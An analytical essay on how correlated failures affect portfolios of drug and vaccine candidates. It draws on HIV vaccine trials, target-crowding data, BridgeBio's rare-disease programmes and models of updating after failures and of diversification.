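In *A Portfolio Approach to Accelerate Therapeutic Innovation in Ovarian Cancer*, Chaudhuri, Cheng and colleagues (2019) asked physicians and scientists to judge the correlations between 25 possible drug projects, each with a 12.6% chance of getting from Phase 1 to approval. The experts rated each of the 300 pairs as low, low–medium, medium–high or high, and the team converted these ratings to correlations of 0.10, 0.25, 0.75 and 0.90.

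If the projects were independent, all 25 would fail with probability 0.874²⁵, or 3.4%. In the simulation with the experts' correlations, all 25 fail 17.0% of the time, so the chance of at least one approval falls from 97% to 83%. Replacing ten of the projects with ones that have already reached Phase 2 reduces the chance of total failure to 11.9%.

The numbers attached to the labels are guesses that the exercise does not test. The judgements must also be consistent with each other. If drug A has a correlation of 0.9 with B, and B has 0.9 with C, then A and C must have a correlation of at least 0.62, whatever an expert says about that pair. Chaudhuri and colleagues therefore had to adjust the experts' matrix to the nearest consistent one.

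### A simulated fund for rare-disease drugs

Lo and Siah's simulated drug fund shows how correlation affects a portfolio's investors. The fund raises $575 million, with $250 million from senior bonds, $50 million from junior bonds and $275 million from shareholders. It buys 23 pre-clinical projects for rare diseases and tries to bring each through Phase 2 before selling it. The fund pays senior bondholders first, then junior bondholders, and shareholders get what is left.

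Lo and Siah use a one-factor Gaussian copula with a pairwise correlation of 0.20 at each gate. They found no historical estimate of the correlation between drug projects in the literature, so 0.20 is an assumption. They call it relatively conservative because many rare diseases come from a fault in a single gene and the mechanisms are largely unrelated. They also suggest a fund can keep the correlation low by limiting how many projects it buys for any one group of diseases or family of targets.

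To see how much the assumption matters, they vary the correlation from 0 to 0.4, with 100,000 simulated histories for each value. A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point:

| Correlation | Junior bonds default (basis points) | Shareholders lose money | Shareholders earn over 25% a year | Average number of drugs sold after Phase 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 20 | 10.9% | 6.7% | 3.6 |
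| 0.1 | 36 | 15.9% | 10.9% | 3.9 |
| 0.2 | 54 | 19.3% | 14.5% | 4.2 |
| 0.3 | 75 | 22.2% | 17.5% | 4.6 |
| 0.4 | 87 | 24.4% | 20.2% | 4.9 |

Both tails of the distribution get fatter as correlation rises. Shareholders are more than twice as likely to lose money at a correlation of 0.4 as at zero, and three times as likely to earn over 25% a year. Bondholders don't share in the good outcomes, so correlation only adds to their risk. The junior bonds' default risk more than quadruples, though it stays below 1%, and the senior bonds' risk never exceeds about one basis point.

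The default risk is this low partly because the projects are good. On the fund's assumptions, each has a 29% chance of passing all three gates (0.795 × 0.759 × 0.488), three times the chance of a candidate in the running example. Success rates matter at least as much as correlation here. If every transition probability is a tenth lower, the junior default risk at a correlation of 0.2 rises from 54 to 100 basis points, a larger increase than doubling the correlation would cause.

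The last column of the table is odd, because correlation between drugs should not change the average number of successes. The simulation probably uses the same shared factor at every gate, so a drug that passes one gate is more likely to have a favourable factor and to pass the next. With the fund's transition probabilities and a hidden correlation of 0.4, this would raise the chance of passing all three gates from 29% to 38%, enough to explain most of the increase from 3.6 to 4.9 drugs. If so, the default figures understate the harm from correlation, because the higher success rate partly offsets it.

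Other studies of drug portfolios also assume a correlation of 0.2. *Financing repurposed drugs for rare diseases* uses it for a portfolio of eight drugs. *The Health of Nations Fund* (Cho, Singh and colleagues, 2026) extends Lo and Siah's model to eight areas of medicine. Its appendix, *Megafund Simulation Parameters* (2026), sets the correlation at 0.20 for drugs in the same area and 0.05 for drugs in different areas, but cites no estimate for either value. The studies' agreement is therefore not evidence that 0.2 is right.

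### Whether working in stages softens the effect

One argument is that correlation matters less for research than for ordinary investments, because a company can abandon a research project that turns out badly. van Bekkum, Pennings and Smit (2009), in *A Real Options Perspective On R&D Portfolio Diversification*, treat each project as an option, which is a right but not an obligation to invest further. In their main example, a finished project is worth 20 on average, with a standard deviation of 5, and completing it costs 25. The company completes the project only if it turns out to be worth more than 25.

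They simulate two such projects and measure risk by the variance of the total payoff. If the projects' values have a correlation of 0.5, the variance is 30% higher than for unrelated projects. The standard formula for investments that the company cannot abandon gives an increase of 50%. At a correlation of −0.5, the variance falls by 10%, compared with 50% under the standard formula. They conclude that a narrow focus in early research is less risky than it seems, and offer this as one reason small drug firms can succeed with a few related projects.

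An exact calculation confirms the 31% increase and the 10% decrease, but they reflect the same gap between hidden and actual correlation that appears in the copula. When two payoffs have equal variances, the variance of their total exceeds the independent case by a fraction exactly equal to their correlation. The 31% increase therefore means that the payoffs have a correlation of 0.31 when the underlying values have a correlation of 0.5. The option to abandon makes the payoffs less correlated, but a given correlation between payoffs still raises the variance of the total by the same proportion.

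A two-project example also understates the danger for larger portfolios. With n equal projects, correlation raises the portfolio's variance by a fraction (n − 1)ρ over that of independent projects, so a payoff correlation of 0.31 adds 31% for two projects and about 650% for 22.

In the running example, suppose all candidates pass the first gate together or all fail it, each with probability 0.5, and the later gates are independent. This is the all-or-nothing model, in which each candidate that passes the first gate has a 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 chance of success. The independent risks at the later gates reduce the correlation between candidates from 1 at the first gate to 0.11 over the whole pipeline. By the variance measure, two such candidates are only slightly riskier than two independent ones, but the chance of at least one success still cannot exceed 50%, however many candidates there are.

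Staging limits spending on a failed approach, but abandoning a failed candidate doesn't make any other candidate more likely to succeed. If the candidates share their outcome at the first gate, the laboratory learns after a year whether the approach is hopeless, and if it is, the laboratory can stop after spending 22 candidate-years. If they share their outcome at the third gate instead, the chance of a success is still 49.6%, but the laboratory will have spent about 57 candidate-years before it finds out. A planner who suspects a shared cause of failure should therefore try to test for it at the first gate, even if that makes the first stage more expensive.

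The argument also concerns a different goal, because Van Bekkum and colleagues measure the spread of total profits, to which every successful project contributes. Their example of negative correlation is a pair of programmes for similar diseases, where a breakthrough in one reduces the market value of the other. That lower value doesn't matter to a planner who needs only one success.

### How many independent candidates a portfolio is worth

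The effective number of independent candidates is a convenient way to report the damage from correlation. Two definitions are common, and they can give very different values.

One definition compares variances. The share of candidates that succeed varies more from portfolio to portfolio when outcomes are correlated, and the effective number is how many independent candidates would show the same variation:

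n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ].

For 22 candidates and a correlation of 0.2, the effective number of independent candidates is 22/5.2 = 4.2. This number never exceeds 1/ρ, which is 5 here, however large the portfolio is.

The alternative is to compare chances, and to count how many independent candidates would give the same at-least-one probability:

ln(chance that all n fail) / ln(1 − p).

In the beta-binomial model, 22 candidates with a correlation of 0.2 all fail with probability 0.443, so the effective number of independent candidates is ln 0.443 / ln 0.9 = 7.7.

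The variance reflects all clustering of outcomes, including portfolios in which ten candidates succeed instead of two, a difference that is irrelevant if one success is enough. A planner who put 4.2 into the formula for independent candidates would calculate a 36% chance of success, whereas the model gives 56%.

The variance definition can also be the more optimistic one. With the all-or-nothing obstacle and 100 candidates, it gives 8.3, while the definition based on chances gives 6.6. The second figure can never go higher, because the obstacle limits the chance of any success to 50%, which 6.6 independent candidates already reach. The definition based on chances is the right one for judging whether anything will succeed, and it makes the 25 ovarian cancer projects worth about 13 independent ones. This figure is calculated from the model's answer, so it cannot replace the model, and it changes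 with p, the size of the portfolio and the assumed form of the dependence.

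## Shared failure in drug and vaccine development

A model that treated failures as independent gave a well-funded public programme a 99.97% chance of producing an HIV vaccine. As of 2026 no vaccine has been licensed, and *Quantifying how HIV-1 envelope sequence features impact vaccine efficacy* (2026) reports that 1.3 million people acquired HIV in 2024. The lack of a vaccine may mean that HIV vaccines share causes of failure, or that the success rates in the forecast were too high.

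### The HIV vaccine trials

The decisive test for a vaccine is an efficacy trial, in which large numbers of people at risk receive either the vaccine or a placebo and researchers compare infections in the two groups. These are the main HIV trials:

| Trial | Vaccine | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| VAX003 and VAX004 | gp120, a protein from the virus's outer envelope | No protection |
| STEP | Adenovirus 5 carrying HIV genes | No protection, and more infections among some vaccinated men |
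| HVTN 505 | DNA, then adenovirus 5 | No protection |
| RV144 | Canarypox virus, then gp120 | 31.2% fewer infections |
| HVTN 702 | RV144's approach, adapted to southern Africa | No protection |
| Imbokodo | Adenovirus 26 with "mosaic" HIV genes, plus an envelope protein | 25.2% fewer infections, not statistically significant; stopped in 2021 |
| Mosaico | Nearly the same as Imbokodo | No protection; stopped in 2023 |
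| PrEPVacc | DNA-based, with boosters | Stopped early |

RV144, which enrolled 16,402 people in Thailand, is the only one of the nine trials with a statistically significant benefit. *Navigating the Complexities of HIV Vaccine Development* gives its p-value as 0.04. This result may have been luck, because if none of the vaccines worked, the chance that at least one of the nine trials would look this good is about one in six. The protection was also too weak for general use, and the adapted version of the vaccine failed in South Africa.

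Nine trials amount to fewer than nine independent attempts when some of them test the same vaccine. Imbokodo and Mosaico, for example, gave the same adenovirus vaccine to different populations (*Nucleic Acid Vaccines Encoding Proteins and Virus-like Particles for HIV Prevention*). *ALVAC-prime and monomeric gp120 protein boost* (2025) counts six vaccine concepts that have completed evaluation.

The obstacle researchers mention most often is HIV's diversity. *Advanced Therapies for Human Immunodeficiency Virus* describes the rapid mutation and recombination of the virus's envelope protein as a major difficulty for vaccine design. This diversity could defeat any vaccine that trains the immune system on only a few versions of the virus. The mosaic vaccines used computer-designed sequences to cover many strains but still failed, so either they did not cover enough or diversity is not the only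 problem.

Other explanations apply to only some of the vaccines. *Clinical immunogenicity assessment of HIV/AIDS vaccines* attributes the failure of HVTN 702 to weak and short-lived antibodies against one region of the envelope. It links the extra infections among uncircumcised men in STEP to existing immunity to adenovirus 5, which would not affect a gp120 vaccine.

A misleading test can also be a shared cause of failure. The mosaic vaccine protected 67% of monkeys against a related virus, according to *HIV Vaccine Development at a Crossroads*, but both human trials stopped for futility. If success in monkeys is a poor predictor of success in people, every candidate that developers choose based on monkey tests has the same weakness.

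### Shared obstacles or low success rates

At the success rates in the 2002 forecast, a vaccine has a 30% chance of passing both Phase 2 and Phase 3. If the six concepts were independent, all of them would fail about 12% of the time. At the later rates for "unprecedented" vaccines, the chance of passing both phases is 2%, and all six would fail 89% of the time. Low success rates are therefore enough to explain the record without any correlation between the concepts.

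Correlation alone explains it less well. If the forecast's 34 candidates had each kept their 23% chance of success but had a pairwise correlation of 0.2, the chance of at least one vaccine would still have been about 90% in the beta-binomial model.

A severe shared obstacle and a low independent success rate are nearly impossible to tell apart from failures alone. The table compares two models in which each concept has a 2% chance of success (illustrative):

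| | Independent, 2% each | 90% chance of an obstacle that stops all, otherwise 20% each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance that six concepts all fail | 89% | 93% |
| Candidates needed for a 90% chance of success | 114 | Impossible |
| Next candidate's chance after a first success | 2% | 20% |

Six failures barely favour either model, although under one a funder should expand the portfolio and under the other no portfolio of this kind can reach the target. A first success would be much more informative, because others should soon follow if a shared obstacle was the problem.

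Researchers can also look for evidence before a first success, for example by measuring whether a vaccine overcomes the suspected obstacle. If a vaccine produced lasting antibodies against most HIV strains and still failed to protect people, strain diversity could not be the main explanation. If vaccines protected people only when they produced such antibodies, the case for a shared obstacle would be strong.

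Comparing diseases would also help show whether failures are shared. If failures were independent and success rates similar, successes would be spread fairly evenly across diseases, whereas shared obstacles would leave some diseases with several working vaccines and others with none. Several very different COVID-19 vaccines worked while every HIV vaccine failed, which fits shared obstacles. But immunologists already had reasons to expect HIV to be harder, and a difference that planners can foresee belongs in the success rates assigned to each disease.

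The two explanations also overlap. If planners lowered the success rates for HIV vaccines because so many had failed, the new rates may already include the effect of a shared obstacle. The rates would then be right for a single candidate, but treating candidates as independent would still give the wrong chance of success for a portfolio.

### Crowding around the same targets

There are enough records on ordinary drugs to look for shared failure directly. A drug's biological target is the molecule it acts on, usually a protein. If the target does not matter for the disease, every drug aimed at it will fail.

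Conter and Ion combine two commercial databases, Trialtrove (about 408,000 clinical trials) and Pharmaprojects (about 104,000 drugs). The 47,546 drugs with a recorded target share only 3,464 targets, an average of 13.7 drugs per target. The number of drugs entering Phase 1 per target in use rose from 1.04 in 1998 to 1.99 in 2023.

They measure clustering with the Gini index, which is 0 if every target has the same number of drugs and approaches 1 if a few targets have nearly all of them. Among drugs entering Phase 1, the index rose from 0.21 to 0.39 over the same 25 years. Much of this rise could be due to the increase in the average number of drugs per target, from 1.04 to 1.99. The index includes only targets with at least one drug, so it tends to be low when there is about one drug per target. Even if companies picked targets at random, that increase would raise the index from about 0.04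 to 0.28. The number of drugs per target is therefore clearer evidence of crowding.

*The Clinical Trials Puzzle* (Vasan, Morselli Gysi and Barabási, 2023) found that over 96% of trials registered up to 2020 involved targets that earlier trials had tested. That figure overstates the crowding among new candidates, since half of the drug trials tested only approved drugs. Of the 339 new drugs that entered trials between 2011 and 2020, only 88 had new targets, which is a better measure of that crowding.

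In their statistical model, a protein already targeted by ten drugs has eight times the odds of being chosen as the target of another, compared with an untargeted protein. New targets also tend to interact with old ones. Of the 51 proteins first tested in trials in 2010, 45 interact directly with a protein from an earlier trial. Two drugs with different targets may therefore still depend on the same biological theory.

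A target that companies have tested before may still be unproven. Conter and Ion find that 65% of drugs in trials starting in 2023 had targets with no previous approval, up from 32% in 1993. Together, the two studies suggest that many companies are pursuing the same unproven targets, the situation in which a shared failure would do the most damage.

### How strongly approvals go together

To test whether drugs with the same target tend to succeed or fail together, Conter and Ion compare each programme's outcome with the approval rate of the other programmes aimed at that target. Their sample has 30,546 programmes that reached at least Phase 1. When the other programmes' approval rate is one percentage point higher, a programme's own chance of approval is 0.94 points higher. This variable explains 20.5% of the variation in outcomes. Controlling for the type of disease, target and mechanism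 reduces the effect only slightly, to 0.89 points.

Conter and Ion do not calculate a pairwise correlation, but their results imply one. In a regression with a single explanatory variable, the share of variation explained divided by the slope equals the covariance between the outcome and that variable, as a fraction of the outcome's variance. Here the variable is the average outcome of the other programmes, so the result is the average correlation between programmes with the same target:

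0.205/0.94 = 0.22.

The correlation of 0.22 between programmes' outcomes is close to the 0.2 that many drug portfolio models assume, but it applies only to programmes with the same target. In Conter and Ion's data, 20.8% of programmes entering Phase 1 win approval. At that rate, twenty unrelated programmes have a 99% chance of at least one approval. With that correlation, the beta-binomial model gives a 79% chance.

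The estimate may be too high for a planner's purposes. The sample contains more programmes than the 17,966 drugs with both trial and target records, so some of the "other" programmes are probably the same drug in another disease. Companies also copy successes. At least nine antibodies against the immune checkpoint PD-1 or its partner PD-L1 have won US approval, and many developers started only after the first ones had worked. These later programmes were already known to have a better chance of success when they began, unlike 20 programmes that start together on an untested target.

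Conter and Ion's example of shared failure is IGF-1R, a growth factor receptor. They report that 16 drugs against it failed in all 183 trials, which they take as a sign of a flawed target. But at their 8.4% approval rate for cancer drugs entering Phase 1, 16 unrelated drugs would all fail about a quarter of the time, so the failures are weaker evidence than they seem. The target also isn't flawed for every disease, since in 2020 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved teprotumumab, an antibody against IGF-1R that Roche had dropped as a cancer drug, for thyroid eye disease.

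### What clustering does to a pooled fund

Conter and Ion also ask whether investors can still reduce their risk by pooling many drugs in one fund. They draw programmes at random from the database, check which were approved, and repeat this 100,000 times for each portfolio size. A single drug fails 79% of the time, while a portfolio of 20 has no approvals less than 1% of the time.

Using real outcomes does not account for the correlation between drugs, although they argue that it does. Random draws from a large pool are almost independent, even if the pool contains clusters. If 20 independent drugs each have a 79% chance of failing, the chance that all of them fail is 0.79²⁰, or 0.9%, which matches their result.

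The same problem undermines their finding that the average correlation between drugs has fallen. When they repeat the simulation for each starting year, the variance of the number of approvals in a 20-drug portfolio falls from 4.79 for 1998 to 2.85 for 2013. They conclude that the growing number of targets has outweighed the crowding. But independent drugs with those years' approval rates, 40% and 17%, would give variances of 4.80 and 2.83. The lower approval rate accounts for the whole decline, so the decline is not evidence of a change in correlation.

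Their claim that larger portfolios are more productive relies on an average of ratios. Average approvals per billion dollars rise from 0.57 for one drug to 1.05 for 20 because the single-drug average gives cheap early failures and expensive successes equal weight. Total approvals divided by total cost is about 1.06 per billion dollars at any portfolio size.

A final simulation keeps related drugs together. It picks a target at random, adds every drug that started on that target in the same year, and repeats this until the portfolio has 20 drugs. The standard deviation of approvals per dollar is higher than with randomly chosen drugs in all 16 years, by 11% to 52% and by about 25% on average. If the standard deviation of the number of approvals were also 25% higher, the average pairwise correlation would be about 0.03. That is far below 0.22 because most pairs in these portfolios still have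 different targets. Conter and Ion think this method is closer to how companies choose drugs, because expertise tends to be specific to a target. They do not report how often these portfolios end with no approvals, which matters to a planner who needs one success.

### Checking the experts' correlations

Planners without such records have to rely on judgement. In the ovarian cancer portfolio of 25 projects, accounting for experts' ratings of each pair raised the estimated chance that every project fails from 3.4% to 17.0%. Chaudhuri and colleagues chose the projects using interviews, a trial registry and published research. Some are closely related, such as three groups of PARP inhibitors (drugs that block a DNA repair enzyme), while others have little in common.

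The rating scale was coarse, with nothing between 0.25 and 0.75. The highest rating, 0.90, is hard to believe for almost any pair. If two projects each have a 12.6% chance of approval and their outcomes have a 0.90 correlation, the success of one raises the other's chance to 91%. If 0.90 is instead the correlation between the projects' hidden scores, the chance still rises to about 71%.

Conter and Ion's data also suggest that the top ratings are too high. An outcome correlation of 0.22 between programmes with the same target corresponds to a hidden correlation of about 0.4, well below the second-highest rating, 0.75. Some pairs of drugs are more alike than the average pair with the same target, but the experts would need evidence to justify a figure as high as 0.90.

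The 300 ratings also make little difference to the main result. A one-factor Gaussian copula with a hidden correlation of 0.2 for every pair gives nearly the same 17% chance that all the projects fail. Lowering the correlation to 0.1 reduces that chance to about 10%. The ratings are more useful for deciding which projects to combine, because they show which pairs are most likely to fail together.

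Nobody has compared these ratings with what later happened to the projects. A better exercise would ask experts for forecasts that can be compared with trial results, such as how likely project B is to succeed if project A fails in Phase 2. Modelers could convert the answer into a correlation, and an expert who rates many pairs would eventually have a track record.

### Unrelated genetic diseases

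BridgeBio, a company founded in 2015, tries to avoid shared failure by developing drugs for many different genetic diseases. Kumar, Lo and colleagues argue in *Applications of Portfolio Theory to Accelerating Biomedical Innovation* (2024), as Lo and Siah did for their simulated fund, that the diseases have largely unrelated mechanisms, so the failure of one drug should have little bearing on whether the others succeed.

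This account comes from the company's chief executive, its finance chief, a vice president and a director. The director, Andrew Lo, also co-wrote the studies of the simulated rare-disease fund and the ovarian cancer portfolio. The approvals are FDA decisions and do not depend on the company's account.

BridgeBio had started more than 30 programmes by 2024. These are the most advanced:

| Drug | Disease | Outcome by late November 2026 |
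| --- | --- | --- |
| Nulibry | A fatal metabolic disorder in infants | Approved in 2021 |
| Truseltiq (infigratinib) | Bile duct cancer | Approved in 2021, withdrawn in 2024 |
| Attruby (acoramidis) | A form of heart failure | Missed its first goal in 2021, approved in 2024 |
| Welgemda | A form of muscular dystrophy | Approved in November 2026 |
| Encaleret | A calcium disorder | FDA decision due in May 2027 |
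| Infigratinib | The most common form of dwarfism | Positive Phase 3 results |

Truseltiq left the market because BridgeBio's partner thought sales would be too low to justify the further studies the FDA required. Gardner (2026) reports in *FDA approves BridgeBio muscular dystrophy drug* that Welgemda will cost nearly $1 million a year. Attruby earned more than $250 million in the third quarter of 2026, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA approves first limb-girdle muscular dystrophy drug* (2026).

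BridgeBio's four approvals from more than 30 programmes are a good record, but they barely test whether the programmes succeed or fail independently. A proper test would need the outcome of every programme, including those the company dropped, and many are still running. BridgeBio is also a well-known example partly because it survived.

The most informative episode began in December 2021, when acoramidis failed to improve how far patients could walk after 12 months. Three other BridgeBio drugs then produced positive early results. One would expect this if the drugs were scientifically unrelated, but three results are weak evidence.

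The programmes were closely linked financially. BridgeBio's share price fell by 67% on the announcement because investors had attributed most of the company's value to a single drug. Raising money became much more expensive, and the company cut 30% of its workforce and paused some programmes. Kumar and colleagues write that none of the other medicines had become less likely to succeed. That may be true of the science, but pausing a programme makes its medicine less likely to reach patients, at least on time.

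BridgeBio survived largely because it had raised more than $2 billion in the 19 months before the failure. In July 2023, acoramidis met its main goal, which combined deaths and hospital admissions for heart problems, after 30 months of treatment.

Lack of funding is also a shared cause of failure across the industry. Conter and Ion find that it accounted for 7.8% of terminated US trials in 2023, up from 2.2% in 2000. Across their whole sample, these terminations are more common when stock market sentiment is poor. A planner who estimates correlations from biology alone will miss this risk. A funder can reduce it by setting aside enough money at the start to carry every successful candidate through the next gate.

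Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that their drugs might be correlated in hidden ways, for example because several use the same technology. They also accept that the approach suits some fields better than others. In Alzheimer's disease, for example, they consider projects too closely related.

BridgeBio can keep the correlations between its projects low because any profitable drug counts as a success, whatever disease it treats. A funder that needs an HIV vaccine cannot spread its risk by adding a drug for muscular dystrophy. It can only back vaccines that work in different ways, and all of them have to overcome the same virus.

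## Choosing the next candidates after early failures

When the first candidates in a portfolio fail, a planner has to decide whether to start more of the same kind, switch to another kind or stop. If candidates fail independently, early failures don't change the chances of the rest, so the eleventh candidate in the running example still has a 10% chance of success after ten failures. If candidates share causes of failure, each failure makes a shared cause more likely, and the planner should lower the estimated chance of success for every similar candidate that remains.

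The all-or-nothing obstacle has a 50% chance of being present, and each candidate has a 20% chance of success if it is absent. Ten failures in a row are certain with the obstacle and have a probability of 0.8¹⁰ = 0.107 without it. After ten failures, the chance that there is no obstacle falls from 50% to 0.107/1.107 = 9.7% by Bayes' rule, so the next candidate's chance of success is 0.097 × 0.2, or 1.9%.

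In the beta-binomial model, k failures simply add k to the parameter b, so the next candidate's chance is a/(a + b + k). With a correlation of 0.2, ten failures reduce it to 0.4/14, or 2.9% (illustrative):

| Failures so far | Independent | Beta-binomial | All-or-nothing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 10% | 8.0% | 8.9% |
| 5 | 10% | 4.4% | 4.9% |
| 10 | 10% | 2.9% | 1.9% |
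| 22 | 10% | 1.5% | 0.15% |

The last two columns diverge after a long run of failures because the beta-binomial model allows for a problem that is very hard but not impossible.

These figures assume that the planner knows only that the candidates failed, but where they failed also matters. Suppose the obstacle acts only at the third gate, where all candidates fail if it is present and all pass if it is absent. Ten failures at the first two gates then leave the next candidate's chance of success at 10%, while a single failure at the third gate reduces it to zero.

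Failures also push back the forecast date. Suppose a laboratory has nothing in progress, starts one candidate now and another every six months, and each stage has a fixed duration. If candidates are independent, seven give an even chance of success, so the median date of the first success is nine years away, however many have already failed. In the beta-binomial model, the median is 13.5 years away before any failures, 25 years after five failures, 36.5 after ten and 60 after twenty, so each failure adds more than two years. With the all-or-nothing obstacle there is no median date, because the chance of ever succeeding with such candidates is at most 50% at the start and 9.7% after ten failures.

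Even a sound forecast slips when candidates keep failing, so repeated slips do not prove that the forecaster is biased.

### When a failure raises the chance of the rest

In some searches, each failure raises the chance that the next candidate will succeed. *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search* (Falk, Lipson and Konold, 1994) gives the example of a letter that has an 80% chance of being in a desk with eight drawers. Each drawer starts with a 10% chance. After seven empty drawers, the chance that the letter is in the desk has fallen to 33%, but the chance that it is in the last drawer has risen to 33%.

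The difference is that only one drawer can hold the letter. Benkert and Letina (2024), in *Never-ending Search for Innovation*, describe a case with both effects. After Alphonse Laveran discovered the malaria parasite in 1880, researchers wanted to know how it spread. Failing to find it in soil could mean that their methods could not detect it, which would make searching water less promising. But if the methods worked, the same failure made water a more likely source.

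Benkert and Letina model a search in which at most one project can work and some projects cost far more than others. They prove that a researcher who finds it worthwhile to start should continue until the search succeeds, even though success may be impossible. The researcher's effort shrinks towards zero over time, so the result depends on being able to buy ever smaller amounts of research. If projects come in whole units, as drug candidates do, the next one eventually costs more than a success is worth, and the search ends.

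Early failures should raise a planner's confidence in the remaining candidates if all the candidates are competing answers to one question, but lower it if they rely on the same assumption. Vaccines mostly fall into the second group because several can work against the same disease.

### What a different kind of candidate is worth

Variety raises a portfolio's ceiling because different kinds of candidate face different obstacles. If the obstacles are unrelated and each is present with probability 0.5, all m candidates of one kind fail with probability

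f = 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8ᵐ,

and all candidates of k kinds fail with probability fᵏ. For 11 candidates f is 0.543, so two such groups both fail with probability 0.295. The table divides 22 candidates as evenly as possible (illustrative):

| Kinds | Chance with 22 candidates | Ceiling with many of each kind |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 49.6% | 50% |
| 2 | 70.5% | 75% |
| 3 | 78.6% | 87.5% |
| 4 | 82.4% | 93.8% |
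| 11 | 88.7% | 99.95% |
| 22 | 90.2% | Over 99.99% |

Adding a second kind brings by far the largest gain. With three kinds, no number of candidates can reach 90%, so a planner with that target needs at least four kinds.

Candidates of a new kind are often weaker than the favourite, and the updating table shows how much weaker they can be and still be worth choosing. An extra candidate matters only if the others fail, so the planner should compare candidates by their chance of success in that case. With ten candidates of one kind already in the portfolio, an eleventh of the same kind has a 10% chance on its own but only a 1.9% chance if the first ten fail. An unrelated candidate with a 2% chance is therefore slightly better if it costs the same. In the beta-binomial model, the unrelated candidate would need a 2.9% chance to match the eleventh.

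The planner may be wrong that the new candidate is unrelated. Suppose it has a 4% chance of success, but there is an even chance that it faces the old obstacle. After ten failures, its chance of success is then about 2.4%, which is still higher than that of another candidate of the first kind.

Ahuja, Athey and colleagues (2021), in *Preparing for a Pandemic*, used this kind of model to advise governments on COVID-19 vaccines. A vaccine succeeds only if no problem arises at any of four levels: all vaccines against the virus, the technology platform, the subcategory within the platform, and the individual candidate. In August 2020 they set the chance of no problem at 0.9 for the virus, 0.8 for established platforms, 0.8 for each subcategory and 0.5 for a candidate in Phase 3. They set it at 0.6 for the RNA platform, which no approved human vaccine had used. They based these numbers on expert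 discussions and historical data.

On these figures, an RNA vaccine in Phase 3 has a 22% chance of success and one on an established platform has a 29% chance. Eight Phase 3 candidates from a single subcategory of an established platform have a 57% chance of at least one success. Replacing two of them with two RNA vaccines from one subcategory raises that to 69%, even though each RNA vaccine is individually less likely to succeed. No mixture can raise the chance above 90%, because variety doesn't help if no vaccine works against the virus.

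Operation Warp Speed, the American vaccine programme, followed a similar principle. General Gustave Perna, its chief operating officer, told the Senate (Perna (2021), in *Federal Coronavirus 2019 Response*) that the team sought two candidates on each of four platforms. By then the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines had emergency authorisation. Both used RNA, which Ahuja and colleagues had rated below the established platforms. A planner who backed only the highest-rated platform could have missed both vaccines, though one outcome can't show that the ratings were wrong.

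### All at once or in waves

Starting every candidate at once saves time, while starting them in waves lets the planner use early results. Suppose a laboratory has two kinds of candidate, 11 of each, with fixed durations. If it starts all 22 at once, it has a 70.5% chance of a success by year 6 and uses about 57 candidate-years of work. If it starts the second kind only after every candidate of the first has failed, the eventual chance of a success is still 70.5%, and the average work falls to 44 candidate-years. But the chance of a success by year 6 is only 46%, and the second wave may not produce one until year 12.

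An early test for the obstacle removes most of this delay. When each kind's obstacle acts at the first gate, the laboratory can start the second wave after one year if the first kind proves hopeless. With this early test, its chance of a success by year 7 is 69%, and it still uses an average of 44 candidate-years.

Loch, Terwiesch and Thomke (1999), in *Parallel and Sequential Testing of Design Alternatives*, work out the best waves for a problem where exactly one of N designs is right. If a test costs c and each round of testing causes a delay that costs d, the best plan depends on

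n = ½ + √(¼ + 2cN/d),

rounded down. The number of waves is n − 1, because the formula counts a last, empty one. With 20 equally likely designs and a delay that costs as much as two tests, n is 5, and the four waves contain 8, 6, 4 and 2 designs. On average this takes 13 tests and two rounds, compared with 20 tests and one round if the designer tests everything at once.

It is therefore better to use more waves when tests are expensive and fewer when they are slow. Loch and colleagues also show that parallel work is better when tests are unreliable, because the designer learns less from each result. Their model assumes that a solution exists, so it leaves out the main benefit of waves when candidates share an obstacle, which is finding out when to stop.

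That benefit is easy to calculate if delay does no harm. Suppose a success is worth 100 times the cost of a candidate. With the all-or-nothing obstacle, a planner who must start every candidate at once should start 11. A planner who can wait for each result should stop after a success or after 14 failures, when the next candidate's chance of success falls below 1%. Waiting reduces the average number of candidates started to 9.4 and raises the chance of success from 46% to 48%.

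Learning from early results can make a losing programme worthwhile. In *Optimal Sequential Exploration*, Bickel and Smith (2006) analyse six possible oil wells, simplified from a consulting project. Each well loses money on average, so drilling them all together or on a fixed schedule is not worthwhile. Drilling one at a time and reacting to the results is worth $14.4 million. The best plan starts with a well that has a 53% chance of striking oil and is closely linked to another, and stops drilling if that first well is dry. It never includes the well with the highest chance, 83%, because that well loses money on average and gives no information about the others.

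Bickel and Smith note that researchers with several related projects face a similar problem. But most of the oil company's gain comes from drilling more nearby after a success. A planner who needs only one success has no use for that and gains only by learning from failures.

In a pandemic, the harm from delay can outweigh all of this. Ahuja and colleagues leave learning from earlier vaccines out of their model. Operation Warp Speed ran six candidates in parallel and paid for factories before the trials had finished.

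### How drug developers react to rivals' failures

Krieger (2021), in *Trials and Terminations*, tested whether companies update in this way. He used the Cortellis database to follow 10,639 Phase 2 projects, each a drug paired with a disease, between 1997 and 2014. He recorded when rivals abandoned related projects in Phase 2 or 3. He then compared how often companies ended their own projects within two quarters of such news with how often they ended projects of the same age and disease area without it.

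After a competitor's drug failed, companies ended their own projects at a 109% higher rate if the drug had the same target and was for the same disease, and at a 17% higher rate if it had the same target but was for a different disease. A failure in the same disease with a different target had no clear effect on average, perhaps because it provides little technical information and removes a competitor. Krieger reports a 23% rise for all same-target failures together, but his coefficient of 0.274 implies 32%.

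The response is small in absolute terms. Companies ended an average of 1.2% of projects per quarter, so even at double that rate, about 95% of projects survive the next six months. A small response is reasonable if one failure is weak evidence. At the correlation of 0.22 implied by Conter and Ion's data, a single failure lowers the chance that another programme with the same target succeeds from 20.8% to about 16%, which should stop only projects that were already marginal.

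Two drugs with the same flaw might also fail at about the same time without either company learning from the other. Krieger finds no rise in terminations in the three quarters before the news, and similar effects among projects too young to have finished a typical Phase 2 trial, so coincidence is unlikely to explain the whole effect. Some companies also cited a competitor's failure as their reason for stopping. NewLink Genetics did so when it stopped a melanoma trial after Incyte's cancer drug epacadostat, which had the same target as NewLink's drug, failed in 2018.

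Hsu, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Information Disclosure and Peer Innovation*, find the same behaviour after a 2007 act required American drug companies to publish detailed trial results. The companies suspended more projects and started fewer, mainly because they learned from each other's failures.

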